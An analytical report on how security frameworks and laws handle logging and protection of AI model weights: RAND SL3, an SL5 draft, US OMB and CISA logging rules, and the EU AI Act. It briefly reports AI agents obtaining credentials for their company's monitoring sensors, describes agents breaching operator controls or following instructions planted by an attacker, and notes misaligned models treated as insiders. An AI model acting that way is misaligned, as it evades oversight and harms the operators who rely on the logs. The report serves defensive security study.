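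### RAND's controls against criminals and insiders

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels for model weights, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last. In announcing the work, RAND (2024) recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and setting up programmes to catch malicious insiders. These measures weren't widespread, but RAND thought companies could adopt them within a year. It offered the levels as guidelines, not as part of a compliance regime.

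RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies 262 controls for the third level. The controls address 31 attack routes that organised criminals and insiders could realistically use, and RAND designed them so a company could introduce them step by step over 6 to 12 months.

RAND adapted the controls from NIST's catalogue of safeguards. These are the catalogue's main controls on audit records, monitoring and insiders:

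| NIST control | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| AU-2 | decide which events to log |
| AU-6 | review the records for signs of misuse |
| AU-9 | protect the records from unauthorised access, change and deletion |
| AU-9(3) | use cryptography to protect the records' integrity |
| AU-11 | keep the records for a set period |
| SI-4 | monitor the system for attacks |
| PM-12 | run an insider threat programme that involves several departments |

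NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls for each organisation to fill in, such as how often staff review the records (AU-6) and how long the organisation keeps them (AU-11). Unless a framework sets the retention period, one company can keep its logs for 30 days and another for five years, and both can correctly report that they have adopted AU-11.

A company can also meet the basic version of AU-9 with file permissions alone. AU-9(3) adds hashes and signatures, but it is an optional extra that NIST includes only in its baseline for high-impact systems. When a company reports that it protects its audit records, it's therefore worth asking whether it meets AU-9(3) or only the basic version.

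### SL5 and the most capable states

The fifth level is for a company whose models can do much of its AI research, which would make those models worth a major effort by a foreign government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft is from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies and wants this level of protection to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

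The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and staff vetting. It has no audit controls of its own. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to take most of their other controls from existing government baselines. They plan to work out the details in later versions.

Tamper-evident logging appears in one sentence, which calls for companies to keep checking the attestations of their AI chips and to record the results in a tamper-evident log. This would give a company a protected record of the software that handled its weights, similar to what Apple's phones check before each request. The sentence doesn't specify a hash chain, a Merkle tree or an outside party to hold the log heads.

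The draft also requires the company to record which version of the screening software checked each piece of outside data. If the company later gets a better detector for poisoned training data, it can find the items that only the old detector has checked.

To address insider threats, the draft assigns each job one of five sensitivity levels. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of activity on the most restricted systems at the highest. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be at the highest level. The draft also counts misaligned AI models as insiders, but leaves measures specific to them for later.

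Under the most interesting measure, which hardly depends on logs, companies would keep the weights in isolated networks and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. The 200-gigabyte download in the CloudTrail example took less than three minutes. At one megabit per second, it would take 18.5 days. Even a slow security team could stop that theft, since less than half of the file would have left after a week. The draft doesn't specify a limit because it would depend on the size of the model.

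Such a limit also affects monitoring, because log entries have to pass through the same connection. One megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes a day for all outgoing data, including the model's answers. Detailed logs would mostly have to stay inside, though someone could carry a 32-byte log head out on paper. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave. OpenAI's new monitors read that reasoning, so a company that took this advice would have to run such monitors inside the isolated network.

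### The US government's new logging rules

In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced logging rules from 2021. The new memorandum, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14; Vought, 2026), requires federal agencies to organise their logs around spotting suspicious activity as it happens and reconstructing attacks afterwards.

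The logs must identify who performed each operation, which data someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and who gained new permissions. They must also help investigators work out how much data an incident affected. The logs must therefore record reads, so an agency that stores its files with Amazon can't rely on CloudTrail's default settings.

The rules also cover systems that other organisations run on an agency's behalf, so they could apply to an AI company that hosts a chatbot for a government department. They exempt national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems.

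Agencies work through four levels. The dates below count from 20 August 2026, when CISA published its accompanying guide.

| Level | Deadline | Machines in the inventory | Share of the inventory with the required logs | Shortest retention | Protection of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | 6 months | none specified |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | 12 months | encrypted in storage |
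| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | 12 months, of which 3 searchable | also encrypted in transit and "regularly hashed for veracity" |
| 4 | none | 95% | 95% | 12 months, of which 6 searchable | also temporary access rights and two approvals to retire old logs |

Searchable logs are ready for immediate use, while the others may first need somebody to fetch them from an archive.

The two percentages multiply. At Level 3, an agency needs logs from 90% of the machines in an inventory that may list only 90% of its machines, so the minimum is 81% of all machines. The agency could therefore have no logs from nearly a fifth of its machines, and an intruder could use any of them. At Level 1, the minimum is 35%.

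The memorandum is also inconsistent about log retention. Its general baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but Level 3, the highest level with a deadline, requires only three months. An agency could therefore reach Level 3 on time and still fail to meet the baseline.

The hashing rule is a step towards tamper evidence, but it omits most of what makes hashes useful. It sets no interval and doesn't require agencies to link the hashes, sign them or store them separately from the logs.

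### CISA's test of whether logs are usable

CISA's *Logging Reference Architecture* focuses more on how an organisation uses its logs. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* explains that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless if its entries arrive late, lack important details or have unreliable timestamps. OpenAI's agent transcripts had unreliable timestamps.

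The guide separates logs that must be immediately searchable, logs that can go into cheaper storage, and logs that need immutable storage because they may serve as evidence. It warns against making the SIEM the only lasting copy, because a SIEM changes entries as it processes them.

CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data, which can't replace the original record. If a language model dismisses an alert, an agency should keep the log entries the model read and enough information for someone to challenge the decision. People should also review any action with serious legal, operational or privacy consequences.

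Two appendices contain checklists, one of which covers whether the organisation would notice if its logging got worse. One way to check is to plant test events like those that exposed Microsoft's gaps. CISA encourages organisations outside the federal government to use the checklists too.

The guide is more relevant to AI than the memorandum's list of events suggests. According to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), the guide calls for logs of prompts, outputs, agents' actions and a model's lineage (the earlier models and data it came from).

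### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main logging duty applies to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, judges creditworthiness or identifies people remotely by their faces. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The rule would probably cover the bank's chatbot if the bank used it to assess whether customers could repay a mortgage, but not if it only explained the mortgages on offer.

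Article 12 mostly lists purposes, not fields. The log has to help reveal when the system becomes dangerous or undergoes a substantial modification. It also has to support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Only systems for remote biometric identification get a list of minimum contents:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
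- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

Catching thieves isn't among the purposes. A provider could meet Article 12 in full without recording who read its model weights or training data.

The logging articles do not require tamper evidence either. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists poisoned training data and manipulated inputs among the threats, but not altered logs. A provider that keeps its logs in a plain text file that its own staff can edit may therefore satisfy the wording of the Act, though the file would be weak evidence in court.

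The details of the Act's requirements depend largely on technical standards. European standards bodies have been preparing one for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and others for cybersecurity. Once the European Commission formally lists a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If the final logging standard leaves tamper evidence optional, companies will have little reason under the Act to add it.

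The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. So as of December 2026, Article 12 doesn't yet require anyone to keep a log.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for these models and their physical infrastructure. It comes closer than any other part of the Act to protecting weights, but the article itself doesn't specify which accesses a company must log or for how long.

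### How long to keep the entries

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. For many products, a court could therefore still consult the documentation of how the system was meant to work long after its activity logs had been deleted.

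OMB cut its log retention periods because of cost. According to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*, the 2021 rules required 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for priority logs. An agency producing a terabyte of these logs a day would have kept about 913 terabytes, including 365 in active storage. Under the new baseline, it would keep 365 terabytes, with about 183 searchable.

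The old rules also proved hard to follow. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed a 2023 deadline. The agencies cited staffing and technical limits. In Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026), CISA says that keeping data doesn't help much if nobody can search it in time.

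Still, a year of logs is short for some investigations. It would have let Microsoft's customers recheck about eight of the nine months of the Defender gap, compared with two months for those who kept 180 days of logs. But the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted logs of access to signing keys to be kept for longer than the keys are.

The same approach would suit model weights, which can stay valuable for years. Storage would cost little because the log is small. At two kilobytes per entry, a million reads a day add up to about 730 gigabytes a year. It makes sense to keep those entries for as long as the weights are worth stealing and to delete the far larger records of routine network traffic much sooner.

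Mondaq expects the new US log retention periods to influence what counts as reasonable practice in private companies. That would encourage a company that keeps its logs for 30 days to keep them longer, but it could also give a company that keeps a long record of access to its model weights a reason to delete it after a year.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the log as a target

Mandatory logs can contain the very data that other rules protect. For biometric systems, the Act requires a record of faces that matched a police database and the names of the officials who checked them. Companies that monitor their staff can also break privacy law. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether companies can carry out insider monitoring in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy rules. Apple avoided much of this problem by keeping no general-purpose logs on its AI servers, but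 a bank that must explain its decisions can't do the same.

An append-only log seems to conflict with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. One solution is to keep the customer's text in a separate store and put only a hash in the log. The hash should also cover a long random number, because otherwise somebody could guess a name or a short question and test whether its hash matches. When the customer asks for deletion, the company erases the text and the random number. The hash stays in the log, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can use it to test a guess. The company can no longer prove what the text was, so it has to settle any dispute about the text before erasing it.

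Trade secrets are a fair reason to limit who reads a log, but a weaker reason to keep no log at all. The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain. A company can also deposit log heads with an outsider without revealing any entries.

The risk that attackers will target the logs is more serious. A record of who reads the weights shows attackers whose passwords to steal. The CISA guide calls the logging system "a security-critical capability whose compromise can blind detection" and corrupt evidence. OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring sensors by 19 July. The right response is to let fewer people read the log and to protect it better, because attackers would be even harder to detect without one.

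The case for stricter rules is mostly about situations where a company's own records aren't enough evidence, such as a theft by an insider who helps run the log, a dispute with a customer, or a regulator's check on training data. Anchoring would help in all of these, but neither M-26-14 nor the EU AI Act requires it.

### Who has to look, and who may check

The SL5 draft sets a response deadline in minutes only for alarms in secure buildings. Someone must respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 if it is locked away. The draft has no such deadline for an alert about a weights file.

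M-26-14 asks agencies to monitor activity in real time and respond in a timely manner, but it sets no specific time limit. The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but none for reading logs. A provider of a high-risk system generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and less in the gravest cases. That period starts when the provider learns of the incident, which may take a long time if it never reads its log.

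US agencies have begun to address incidents in which an AI agent itself breaches controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published in October 2026 for organisations that train or test agents. The practices include severity scores for incidents, practice drills and independent external auditors. An event counts as a control incident if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. An agent that follows an instruction an attacker planted in a document counts as instructed, so investigators need a record of what the agent had read, as well as what it did, to identify a control incident.

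Outside access to the logs is limited in all of these schemes. After a suspected breach, a federal agency must give its logs to CISA and the FBI on request. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand the logs that a provider controls, but customers have no general right to read them. In the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

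No major AI company appears to publish enough for an outsider to check its handling of weights against SL3 or the SL5 draft. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but state that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The listing also isn't evidence that either company complies.

Apple comes closest to publishing usable evidence, but its software log and EY's audit cover the servers that handle users' requests, not who can read Apple's model weights. Google's new records for Private AI Compute have the same limit. NVIDIA's signatures don't show who has access inside the company, and the outside review of OpenAI's agents excluded OpenAI's safeguards.
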